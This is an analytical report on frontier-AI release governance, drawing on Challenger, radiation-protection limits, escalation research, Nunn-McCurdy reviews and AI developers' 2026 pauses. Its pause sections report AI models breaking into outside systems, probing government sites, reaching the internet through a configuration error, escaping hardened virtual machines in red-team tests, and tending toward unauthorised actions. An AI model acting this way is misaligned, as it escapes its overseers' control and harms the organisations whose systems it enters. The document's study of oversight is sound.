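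Companies can also end up justifying their safeguards by pointing to one another. Suppose four companies block 99% of dangerous requests, and a fifth releases a similar model that blocks only 80%. Attackers will go to the fifth company, so each of the others can argue that relaxing its filter to 85% would make little difference and still leave it more protective than the fifth. If all four do this and the fifth later improves its filter to 99%, each of the four can defend its 85% by pointing to the other three. None of OpenAI's four conditions requires the company to restore its stricter safeguards once the original reason for relaxing them has gone.

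A limit on the total would prevent both problems, but a single company cannot enforce one. If a reckless rival has already pushed the total past 1.5 per cent, a careful company cannot bring it back down by refusing to release anything. OpenAI's clause responds to this real difficulty, and deleting it without a replacement would require the careful company to give up its business for very little gain in safety.

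### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint, but rubber stiffens in the cold, and the morning was much colder than at any earlier launch. The presidential commission that investigated the accident reconstructed in its 1986 report how a review had approved the flight.

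The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against it. They wanted to wait until the O-rings were at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature on the coldest previous flight. NASA managers challenged the advice on a conference call, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to discuss it privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then approved the launch over the engineers' objections. The commission concluded that the managers had changed their position "to accommodate a major customer".

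Normally a contractor had to show that its equipment was ready to fly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, told the commission that on this call they had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". They didn't have the evidence to do that. The discussion concentrated on flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather, so temperature seemed to matter little. The commission added the undamaged flights and found a much clearer pattern. The O-rings had heat damage on three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above and on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below.

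Because the engineers had to demonstrate danger, unclear evidence was enough to permit the launch, and nobody on the call had to argue that the schedule was worth seven lives. The same evidence would have delayed the launch if the contractor had been required to demonstrate safety.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, wrote in an appendix that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. A cost-benefit calculation that used the managers' figure would have made the risk look a thousand times smaller than one that used the engineers' figure.

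But commercial pressure may not be the best explanation for the Challenger launch. After years of studying the records, the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had followed NASA's rules, not knowingly traded safety for the schedule. O-rings had come back damaged from earlier flights, but the flights had succeeded, and engineers and managers had gradually come to treat the damage as acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. If Vaughan is right, keeping the business case away from the safety reviewers would not have been enough, because the reviewers themselves had come to accept more risk.

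Frontier developers could repeat both mistakes. OpenAI's training guidelines rightly put the burden of proof on the training team, which has to argue that a run is safe. A marginal-risk clause can shift that burden. Once a rival has released a model, an employee who objects to relaxing the safeguards may have to show that relaxing them would add to the danger, and the evidence is likely to be as patchy as Thiokol's. PRINCE2 keeps the burden on the people who want to continue, since the next stage does not start until the board approves it, but the board can still accept a little more risk each time.

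### Setting the limit first

One reply to the objection is to apply the risk limit before anyone looks at the benefits. Reviewers would refuse any model over the limit, whatever it might earn, and use the business case only to choose among models that had passed. An inflated forecast could then prevent the cancellation of a pointless model, but not of an unacceptably dangerous one. A written limit would also help with the drift Vaughan described because, as Stelling and colleagues point out, an explicit tolerance makes any weakening of standards visible.

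Radiological protection has worked this way for decades. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, the expert body whose advice most national rules follow, restated its system in 2007 in its Publication 103. The system has three parts:

- Justification: a decision that changes people's exposure to radiation should do more good than harm.
- Optimisation: exposures should be as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account.
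- Dose limits: a member of the public should receive no more than 1 millisievert a year from all regulated sources together, and a worker no more than an average of 20 a year over five years. (The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that allows for its effect on the body.)

A practice has to satisfy all three. European law, for instance, bans adding radioactive material to toys, even in amounts that would keep every child far below the dose limit, because the benefit is too slight to justify any exposure. Even if a nuclear power station is well worth having, it must not expose its neighbours to more than the limit.

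In radiological protection, dose limits do not apply to someone having a scan or radiotherapy, because the patient both takes the risk and benefits, and a doctor has to judge that the procedure is worth it. A benefit can override the limit only in that sort of case. With frontier AI, much of the risk falls on people who never chose to use the model, so by the same reasoning the safety limit should hold.

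The system also limits how small additions accumulate. The annual limit of 1 millisievert covers a person's total from all regulated sources, and authorities give each source a smaller share, called a dose constraint. In Britain the constraint for a new source is 0.3 millisieverts a year, so villagers living near three new sources operating at their maximum would receive 0.9 millisieverts a year from them. No operator can enlarge its allowance by pointing to a neighbour's emissions. The equivalent for AI would be a limit on the industry's total risk, divided among the developers.

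A justification can also lapse. The European Union's 2013 directive on radiation safety requires governments to consider reviewing an existing practice when there is new and important evidence about its efficacy or consequences, or about other techniques. A better alternative can therefore reopen the question of whether a practice is justified, even if the practice has become no more dangerous. A rival's launch would have the same effect on an AI model under re-justification. This provision is the closest precedent in safety regulation for PRINCE2's review at a stage boundary.

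The comparison is weakest on measurement. A cheap badge can record a worker's radiation dose, and doses from different sources add up in a single unit. AI developers have no equivalent instrument or common unit, so a shared limit would have to start with something cruder, such as a maximum probability for each kind of catastrophe. Some of the probability estimates would be little better than guesses. Even so, putting the limit first doesn't require an exact figure, only that revenue play no part in deciding whether a release is too dangerous.

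### Giving the two judgements different owners

A limit gives little protection if the people who want to release a model also decide whether it is under the limit. The obvious remedy is to have one group argue for the benefits and another judge the danger. British radiation law also separates these roles in decisions about justification. In 2008 the Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, applied for a ruling that new reactor designs were justified. The industry was free to present its best case because the decision belonged to the energy secretary, who ruled in favour of two of the designs in 2010.

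The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, moves AI a little in this direction. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
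2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The last layer may be the most valuable, because an auditor who reports to a board committee can raise objections without going through the executives who want to release the model. Thiokol's engineers objected to launching Challenger, but NASA's most senior launch officials did not hear of it before the launch. PRINCE2's project assurance is independent only of the project manager, so the accord is stricter on this point.

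Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since accepted deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a board committee meeting, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

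The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start". Amodei's description seems about right. The auditor assesses whether controls work, not whether a model is safe enough to release, and none of the four layers gives the auditor a veto. The companies also choose and presumably pay their own auditors, who may hope to be hired again. The safety review would be more clearly separated from the business case if the board committee had to accept the auditor's safety finding before the executives could present their case.

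Separate owners would make it harder to hide a bad trade between safety and commercial gain, but they would still share some of the pressures to make one. Directors answer to investors, and a committee will find it increasingly uncomfortable to keep refusing releases while rivals gain customers. OpenAI's own executives hold its vetoes over training runs, which makes those vetoes even more exposed to these pressures.

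### Sharing the rules

The competitive argument against delaying a release can be sound even when nobody exaggerates. Suppose three months of extra testing would reduce expected harm by $100 million. The delay would cost a company $300 million if its rival did not wait, because customers would leave, and $50 million if both waited. A company acting alone should refuse the delay, even if it counts every dollar of harm to outsiders as its own. If a shared rule made both companies wait, an honest business case at each would favor the delay, since $50 million is less than $100 million.

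OpenAI proposed such a rule on 30 November 2026 in *People must remain in control of the future*, where Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, set out two principles. The first is that developers should accept limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards to pass each capability threshold. Constantin explains that OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies are not left behind. A threshold that applied to everyone would also remove the excuse in OpenAI's own marginal-risk clause, because a rival could not legitimately go first with weaker safeguards.

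OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which comes from the same calculation as training loss. It is *e* raised to the power of the average loss, and lower is better. A loss of 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4, which means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ".

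A perplexity score that everyone calculates on the same text would be harder to dispute than a threshold based on "severe" harm. But perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and much of a model's skill at long tasks with software tools comes from later training, which may hardly improve its predictions of ordinary text. Two models with the same score could therefore differ greatly in ability. OpenAI seems to recognise that the score is not enough, since it wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

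Constantin notes that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if one did not. Downes (2026), in a comment also headed *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because the proposal would require proof of safeguards before each advance, but the missing enforcement matters a lot. In the example above, a company that secretly skipped the three months while its rival waited would avoid the cost of delay and probably gain customers.

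OpenAI also takes for granted that development should continue. Altman and Brockman believe it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so their proposal is about the conditions for continuing, whereas a radiation authority would also ask them to justify continuing at all.

### Slower, or stopped?

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both want to slow AI development, but they disagree about halting it. Amodei considers a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the AI Futures Project's view that AI research and development should pause as soon as possible. The pause would buy time and show China that the United States was serious, and the two countries would then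 try to negotiate a slowdown. If China was determined to race anyway, development should resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

The two positions are therefore closer if diplomacy fails. They differ mainly on how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. Lifland thinks that making the risk very low requires many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown cannot be enough. Lifland reads Amodei as expecting that a domestic slowdown probably can be enough, but acknowledges that Amodei doesn't say so explicitly. Amodei's wider plan does include coordination with China, so they differ partly in emphasis and order.

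Amodei suggests that companies should have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. The AI Futures Project likes the idea but calculates that it would gain little time. Even if the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, the group estimates that the median delay to fully automated AI research would be about two months. For AI that could do nearly all white-collar work, the delay would be three and a half to five months. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day version, which the group expects would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up. Lifland stresses that the main estimates are highly uncertain, and they come from a group that already favours a longer slowdown. Still, two months is far less than the many years Lifland believes are necessary.

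For a business case, the disagreement is about what would happen if the company stopped. Amodei assumes an authoritarian state would build the same technology soon afterwards, so stopping would give up the benefits and prevent little of the harm. Lifland assumes stopping would help bring about an agreement that covers everyone, so it could prevent most of the harm. The same model, with identical test results and revenue forecasts, could pass re-justification on Amodei's assumption and fail on Lifland's. A developer has an obvious interest in choosing Amodei's.

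Amodei and Lifland would both take part of the decision away from the developer. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training, internal deployment and releases that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland sees "many huge problems" with this power but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work on the public's behalf. Both also support compulsory risk assessments each time a company begins training a new frontier model or deploying it internally, two of the points where a refusal can still prevent some of the danger.

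## Do reviews with the power to stop a project use it?

Reviewers with the power to stop a project often delay or change it but seldom end it. This pattern appears in fifty years of research on why people continue failing projects, and in the use of a US law that requires the Pentagon to cancel weapons programmes whose costs rise too far. The pauses that AI developers announced in 2026 have so far followed much the same pattern. The power to stop a project protects people only if reviewers are willing to use it.

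### Why people carry on

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a course of action because it is going badly, or in spite of that. The classic demonstration is Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), in which 240 business students at the University of Illinois played a senior finance officer at a company with falling earnings. Half chose which of two divisions should get $10 million for research and development, and the other half learned that a previous officer had made that choice. All of them then saw how the divisions had performed over the next five years and split another $20 million between the two. The table shows the average amount given to the division that had received the first investment.

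| Who made the first choice | The division then did badly | The division then did well |
|---|---|---|
| The student | $13.1 million | $9.2 million |
| A previous officer | $9.4 million | $8.4 million |

When the results were bad, students who had made the first choice gave the division $3.6 million more than students who hadn't. When the results were good, the difference was only $0.8 million. Giving more money to a struggling division can be sensible because it may need the money more, but both groups saw the same bad results, so need doesn't explain the difference. Staw attributed it to self-justification: people invest again partly to show they were right the first time.

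The students in the experiment may have stuck with the division they chose because they preferred it, rather than because they were responsible for the choice. Anyone who picks a division presumably thinks it is the better one, whereas someone who inherits a predecessor's choice may never have agreed with it. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey tested this in *Preference-Based Escalation* (2009) and found that prior preferences could account for the effect of responsibility. People who had not made the first decision, but would have made the same one, also tended to stick with it.

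Who should conduct the review depends on which explanation is right. A new reviewer will solve the problem if it is self-justification, but if it is an existing belief in the project, the new reviewer must also be someone who doesn't share that belief. Such a person may be hard to find inside a company whose staff joined because they believe in what it is building.

Later work supports the general finding but doesn't settle this dispute. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of 35 years of research, found that people escalate their commitment more when they were responsible for the original decision and when they have already spent more. Reminding them what else the money could do made them less likely to continue. These results give some support to PRINCE2's rule of ignoring past spending, and to including the value of other work in the remaining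 cost.

Escalation is common outside the laboratory too. *Why Software Projects Escalate* (2000), a survey of information systems auditors by Keil, Mann and Rai, suggested that between 30 and 40 per cent of software projects escalated to some degree. The true figure could well be lower, because auditors see a disproportionate number of troubled projects and were judging with hindsight.

### Which remedies work

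In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (1997), Boulding, Morgan and Staelin tested ways to get managers to withdraw a failing product. Managers ran a simulated product launch, then received sales news bad enough to justify withdrawing the product. Many kept it on the market. Giving them better information did little to change this, which is discouraging for any method that relies on an updated report. It helped to commit managers before the launch to a rule for when to stop, and to give the later decision to somebody who had not made the earlier one.

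Simonson and Staw had found something similar in *Deescalation Strategies* (1992). People put less money into a losing product if they had set minimum targets beforehand, expected to be judged on how carefully they decided rather than on the outcome, or had less to fear from failure.

The evidence that a new decision-maker is more willing to give up on a failing project is mixed. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 Californian banks for nine years and found that they recognised and wrote off more bad loans after their senior managers had changed. However, a bank that replaces its managers may be changing its policy on bad loans anyway. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) also found that people with no part in the launch decision persisted with a failing product if they began with a favourable view of it.

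People constrained by a fixed rule may have some control over when it applies. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley studied a bank that watched risky loans more closely and moved some of them to a different lending officer. Their *Banking on Commitment* (2002) reports that these measures seemed to reduce escalation of commitment, but also that officers avoided putting deteriorating loans into the categories that would trigger them.

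A badly chosen rule can also stop the wrong projects. In *Escalation and De-Escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs*, Heath (1995) showed that people who set themselves a budget may quit when they reach it, even if the next pound would bring in more than a pound. A stop rule based on total spending repeats the sunk cost mistake in reverse, by making past spending a reason to stop. The rule should be based on evidence about the project's future, such as the forecast benefit or the result of a safety test.

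PRINCE2's tolerances provide one of the two remedies that worked in the 1997 study. The method largely lacks the other, a new decision-maker, because the same board normally sits at every stage boundary. The executive is therefore in a similar position to Staw's students who had made the first choice.

### What happens on PRINCE2 projects

Very little research shows what boards do at a stage boundary. The most substantial study of PRINCE2 users is probably *Creating Value in Project Management Using PRINCE2* (2010), for which Sargeant, Hatcher and colleagues at Queensland University of Technology gathered users' views. The users thought well of the method, and the accountability it places on project boards was among the things they valued most. But poorly performing boards were also among the main problems they described. They mostly blamed these problems on the organisations applying the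 method rather than on the method itself.

Practitioners call the result PINO, or "PRINCE in name only", because the project has the documents and job titles but not the decisions. A team can update its business case before every boundary even if nobody on the board seriously considers closing the project. The Queensland study measured opinions and did not count how often boards closed a project. Nobody else appears to have published such a count, so PRINCE2's strongest claim, that its boards will stop work they can no longer justify, remains largely untested.

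PeopleCert's predecessor, AXELOS, relied on examples. In March 2020, Edmonds asked why Berlin's new airport was still going ahead when it was 13 years late and billions of euros over budget, and some people thought the terminal should have been demolished in 2012. The airport opened seven months later. Edmonds did not claim that the project should have been stopped, since Berlin may still have needed the airport. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a board that keeps approving a project has good reasons to continue or is just unwilling to stop.

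Stage-Gate, a related method developed by Robert Cooper, offers a rough idea of how often companies take such reviews seriously. Under it, a new product must pass a "gate" before each phase of development. In a 2008 review of the method, Cooper complained of "gates with no teeth", at which managers discuss a project but almost never kill it, and cited benchmarking in which only about a third of companies had rigorous gates throughout. Because he invented the method and consulted on it, Cooper had an interest in concluding that companies were using it badly. Still, he was admitting a weakness in a kind of review he supports, and his account matches what PRINCE2's users said about their boards.

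### A law that makes cancellation the default

The Nunn-McCurdy law, introduced in the early 1980s, gives better evidence because it requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when the unit cost of a major weapons programme rises too far. Unit cost is the programme's cost divided by the number of missiles, aircraft or ships it will deliver. The Pentagon compares its latest estimate with the original baseline and with the current baseline, which it may have revised.

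| Breach | Rise over the current baseline | Rise over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | At least 15 per cent | At least 30 per cent |
| Critical | At least 25 per cent | At least 50 per cent |

Congress added the comparison with the original baseline in 2006. Before that, a programme could reset its baseline and measure cost growth from the higher figure, so costs could double in several steps without a critical breach. The bank's lending officers had found a similar workaround.

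A programme can also breach the limit without any waste. Suppose an aircraft costs $4 billion to develop and $60 million apiece to build. A hundred aircraft would cost $10 billion, or $100 million each. If the air force cuts the order to 60, the total drops to $7.6 billion but the unit cost rises to about $127 million, a critical breach. The trigger is deliberately crude and only sets when somebody has to look at the programme again. The certification that follows is supposed to test whether the programme still makes sense.

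Since 2009, the law has presumed that a programme with a critical breach will end. To save it, the secretary of defense has to certify that:

- the programme is essential to national security;
- no alternative would meet the military requirement acceptably at lower cost;
- the Pentagon's independent cost office considers the new estimates reasonable;
- the programme matters more than the ones that will lose money to pay for it; and
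- its management can control costs from now on.

The Pentagon must also find the root cause of the overrun, restructure the programme and withdraw its most recent approval to proceed. The programme then needs that approval again.

This is a stricter version of a PRINCE2 exception. The threshold is set by law, an independent office checks the numbers, and the project is cancelled if no one acts. The fourth test also requires the department to consider other uses for the money. The meta-analysis found that considering alternatives reduces escalation. If procedure alone could overcome reluctance to stop, we would expect a fair number of cancellations.

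Few programmes have ended after a Nunn-McCurdy breach. In *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted 74 breaches in 47 programmes since 1997. Of those breaches, 39 were critical. At least three programmes, or about 8 per cent of the critical breaches, ended soon afterwards: the Navy's area missile defence system in 2001, an Army reconnaissance helicopter in 2008 and a new presidential helicopter in 2009. A complete list might add one or two, but certification was clearly the usual result. The stronger presumption in favour of termination introduced in 2009 made little difference, although the Pentagon did end an Army radio programme after a breach in 2011.

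Some programmes passed review and were later cancelled anyway. The Pentagon certified the Marine Corps' Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle in 2007. The defense secretary cancelled it in 2011 because the country could no longer afford it, not as a result of the review designed to stop such programmes. The certification may have been right on the information available at the time, but it allowed another three and a half years of spending on a vehicle that never entered service.

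### The Sentinel missile

Sentinel is the Air Force's replacement for the Minuteman III nuclear missile. In January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that its unit cost had risen by at least 37 per cent since 2020, which made the breach critical. By the time the review finished in July, the estimate for the whole programme had risen 81 per cent, from about $78 billion to $140.9 billion. Much of the increase came from the silos, launch centres and cables rather than the missile.

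William LaPlante, the under secretary responsible for buying weapons, certified the Sentinel programme. The Pentagon found no cheaper alternative that met the requirement, and judged Sentinel more important than the programmes whose funding would be cut to pay for it. LaPlante also withdrew Sentinel's approval to enter full development and ordered the Air Force to restructure the programme, accepting a delay of several years.

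The review arguably worked as intended. The overrun forced senior officials to compare Sentinel with other options, and they changed the programme substantially. Money already spent was no reason to cancel, and if a land-based missile force is essential, even $140.9 billion may be worth paying.

The second test measures alternatives against a requirement the military has written. If that requirement closely describes Sentinel, then keeping the old missiles in service longer, or relying more on submarines, will fail the test almost by definition. The first test is also weak, because officials who consider land-based missiles essential will consider them essential at any price. Anthropic's argument for staying at the frontier has the same weakness, since it would justify almost any model.

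The decision also stayed within the department that had wanted the missile. Boulding and colleagues proposed giving the decision to someone new, but the law keeps the same decision-maker and requires them to sign a stronger statement.

### The AI pauses of 2026

AI developers stopped work several times in the second half of 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems or done things nobody had asked them to do. A stop can be a hold, where the work later resumes, rework, where the developer has to change something before going on, or a termination, where the work does not resume.

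| Announced | What stopped | Kind of stop | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI's internal work with its Astra model, where security fell short of new standards | Hold and rework | Safety |
| 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks | Hold and rework | Safety |
| 18 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, with no end date | Hold | Safety |
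| 25 September | OpenAI's training of its most capable models, for about four weeks | Hold and rework | Safety |
| 28 September | OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Termination of that version, rework of the product | Safety, balanced against usefulness |
| 30 November | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Hold and rework | Safety |
| 30 November | Anthropic's general release of new frontier models | Hold and rework | Safety |
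| 30 November | Anthropic's full internal deployment of one model | Hold, with limited use continuing | Safety |

The first of these is the best example of a stop rule fixed in advance. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, long before Astra existed. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches the "Critical" level if, for instance, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. On the night of 6 August, staff concluded that they could not rule this out for Astra. That was enough, without proof that the model was dangerous, for the company to announce the next day that it was pausing any internal activity with Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls.

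The stop was partial, and so was the one that followed. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company went through its research workloads one at a time, restarting some under new controls and keeping others paused until it had moved them to safer systems. It moved safety and alignment work first. It continued smaller training runs while the largest one waited, to collect more evidence about how its models behave. This was finer control than a PRINCE2 board exercises, since the board approves or refuses a whole stage, but it also made the "pause" much less complete than the word suggests. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after its warning.

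The August changes included another stop rule, on a much smaller scale. If OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff therefore have to justify continuing rather than stopping, as Thiokol's engineers would have wanted. Because the company has already decided in favor of pausing, they also don't have to weigh a disruptive interruption against a vague worry during an incident. In the Hugging Face break-in, which happened before the August changes, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to OpenAI.

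The September pause had a vaguer condition. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That leaves OpenAI to decide both what the safeguards should be and how confident it needs to be. OpenAI used the pause to build offline training environments and set its own strongest models to attack them, according to *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which it published on 23 October. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. Reuters published *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) the next day. A company that only wanted to look careful would have had little reason to publish these weaknesses, so OpenAI's report is better evidence of real rework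 than its announcement of the pause was.

### One model withheld

GPT-6.1 Astra is the nearest case in the public record to a termination. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is a large part of what makes an agent worth paying for, but it also makes the agent more likely to look for ways around restrictions. So this is the only case in the table where the company's explanation mentions a benefit, and even here the model failed on safety.

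Seven weeks later, in mid-November, OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. The September decision was therefore a termination for GPT-6.1 but only rework for the product, which was delayed by a few weeks. The Pentagon treated Sentinel in roughly the same way, withdrawing an approval while keeping the programme. This is fine if the fault can be fixed, but it means that even the firmest refusal of the year did not require OpenAI to give up any planned product for longer than one autumn.

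### Anthropic's six weeks

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. By 2 September, Fortune (2026) was describing training pauses at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

The delay that Anthropic's chief executive announced on 30 November was different because no incident had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage announcing it. Anthropic had decided that its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to protect the model's parameters better and to improve its alignment methods. Some reports, including the headline of CyberScoop's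 *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), confused this with a delay in releasing a finished model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports it correctly.

Of the 2026 stops, this one comes closest to a PRINCE2 stage boundary, because the company decided before the work began. Reluctance to waste past spending should be weakest at that point, which may be one reason the company could stop without an incident forcing it to.

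The condition for extending the delay is weaker. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The standard for satisfactory progress is not public, and the people who will judge it are the ones who want to train the model. As worded, the condition lets training go ahead in January unless somebody objects, whereas a PRINCE2 stage cannot start until somebody approves it. The managers in Boulding and colleagues' study did better when a rule set in advance defined what would count as failure. Anthropic could get closer to such a rule by writing down now which attacks on its parameters it must be able to withstand and which test results would postpone the run again.

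Amodei states a very general condition for a real termination. If Anthropic came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, "we would stop". No single test result could show that, and after each disappointing one, people can reply that the next method may work. A company can therefore sincerely intend to stop and still never conclude that the condition has been met.

### What the announcements can show

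All eight stops in the table had safety as their stated reason, and none had a fall in expected benefits. This does not show that AI developers never stop work because it is no longer worthwhile, since they have good reason to announce a safety pause but almost no reason to announce that a model was a poor investment. Commercial cancellations usually become public through leaks, if at all. In May 2025, for example, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had postponed its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough and staff doubted that it justified a release. In effect, Meta applied a re-justification test to the model.

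The same asymmetry makes the safety announcements harder to trust. Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes sceptics who wondered whether "paused for safety" would become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders would have trouble telling a safety pause from a failed run. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post raised a similar doubt about Anthropic, noting that if it had just finished pretraining one set of models, it might have planned to spend those weeks on later training anyway, and the "delay" would not have set it back.

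Some evidence suggests that the delays were not just for show. OpenAI describes "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimates that the new monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20 per cent of what the monitored models use. Liu points out that investors were already unhappy in August, because the company's quarterly operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion and its revenue trailed Anthropic's. That was a bad time to slow down for show, though an excuse might have been useful. Anthropic's statement came less than two weeks after its shares began trading, and a listed company that invents a delay risks being sued by its shareholders and exposed by its staff. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely and often criticises it, thinks that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced into a choice in ways outsiders cannot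 see.

Even the cause of a stop can be unclear. Condon connected OpenAI's September pause with agents that had behaved unexpectedly on government websites, since the company announced the pause hours after disclosing those incidents. A month later, Reuters attributed it to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Both may have played a part. If reporters can't establish why a pause began, the public has little chance of judging whether the problem was solved when it ended.

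The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of data on reviews that ended in approval. Suppose a company announces four pauses in a year. If it held 20 reviews, it stopped one in five, and its reviewers are probably willing to say no. But the announcements would look the same if it had held 400 reviews and stopped one in a hundred. Even a high rate of stopping would not prove that the reviewers had stopped the right runs, since they might have halted four harmless ones and let a dangerous one through.

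The Government Accountability Office could count 74 breaches only because the law makes the Pentagon report every one, including those that end in certification. No AI developer publishes an equivalent record of how many training runs and releases its reviewers considered, how many they refused, and what standard they had set beforehand. Such a record need not reveal anything about a model's design. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could confirm that the record was complete and say whether the chips that were supposed to be idle until January had been used for something else.

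## What happens when a model's abilities jump between reviews?

Even a complete record of a company's reviews would describe a model only as it was on the days it was reviewed. The model keeps changing between reviews, and if its abilities grow fast enough, it can pass a danger level that reviewers thought was still far off.

Between reviews, PRINCE2 relies on tolerances and exceptions, which work only if somebody can forecast the stage well enough to set sensible limits. AXELOS's 2017 manual therefore tells boards to consider how far ahead they can sensibly plan when they decide how long a stage should be. A training team can plan its time, money and computing power months ahead, but it has much more trouble forecasting the model's abilities.

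Project managers also tend to watch for results that fall short. A model that does far better than expected is good for sales, but it may also be the most dangerous thing that can happen during a stage. PRINCE2 lets a board set an upper limit as well as a lower one, so the board could require a team to report an exception whenever a model beats its forecast by more than an agreed amount. To set that limit, the board first needs a forecast from the team.

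### How predictable are a model's abilities?

Developers are best at forecasting loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues showed that loss is proportional to *C*^−0.05, where *C* is the computing power used in training, if developers divide that power well between model size and data. Ten times as much computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11%. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power.

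Knowing that a model's loss will fall by 11 per cent doesn't tell a reviewer whether the model will be able to break into a bank. Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities appear suddenly and can't be predicted simply by extrapolating from smaller models' scores. They called these abilities emergent. For instance, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on some arithmetic problems, while larger versions did much better.

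Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its expected score is *p*^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
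|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

In one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. With scoring that gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves.

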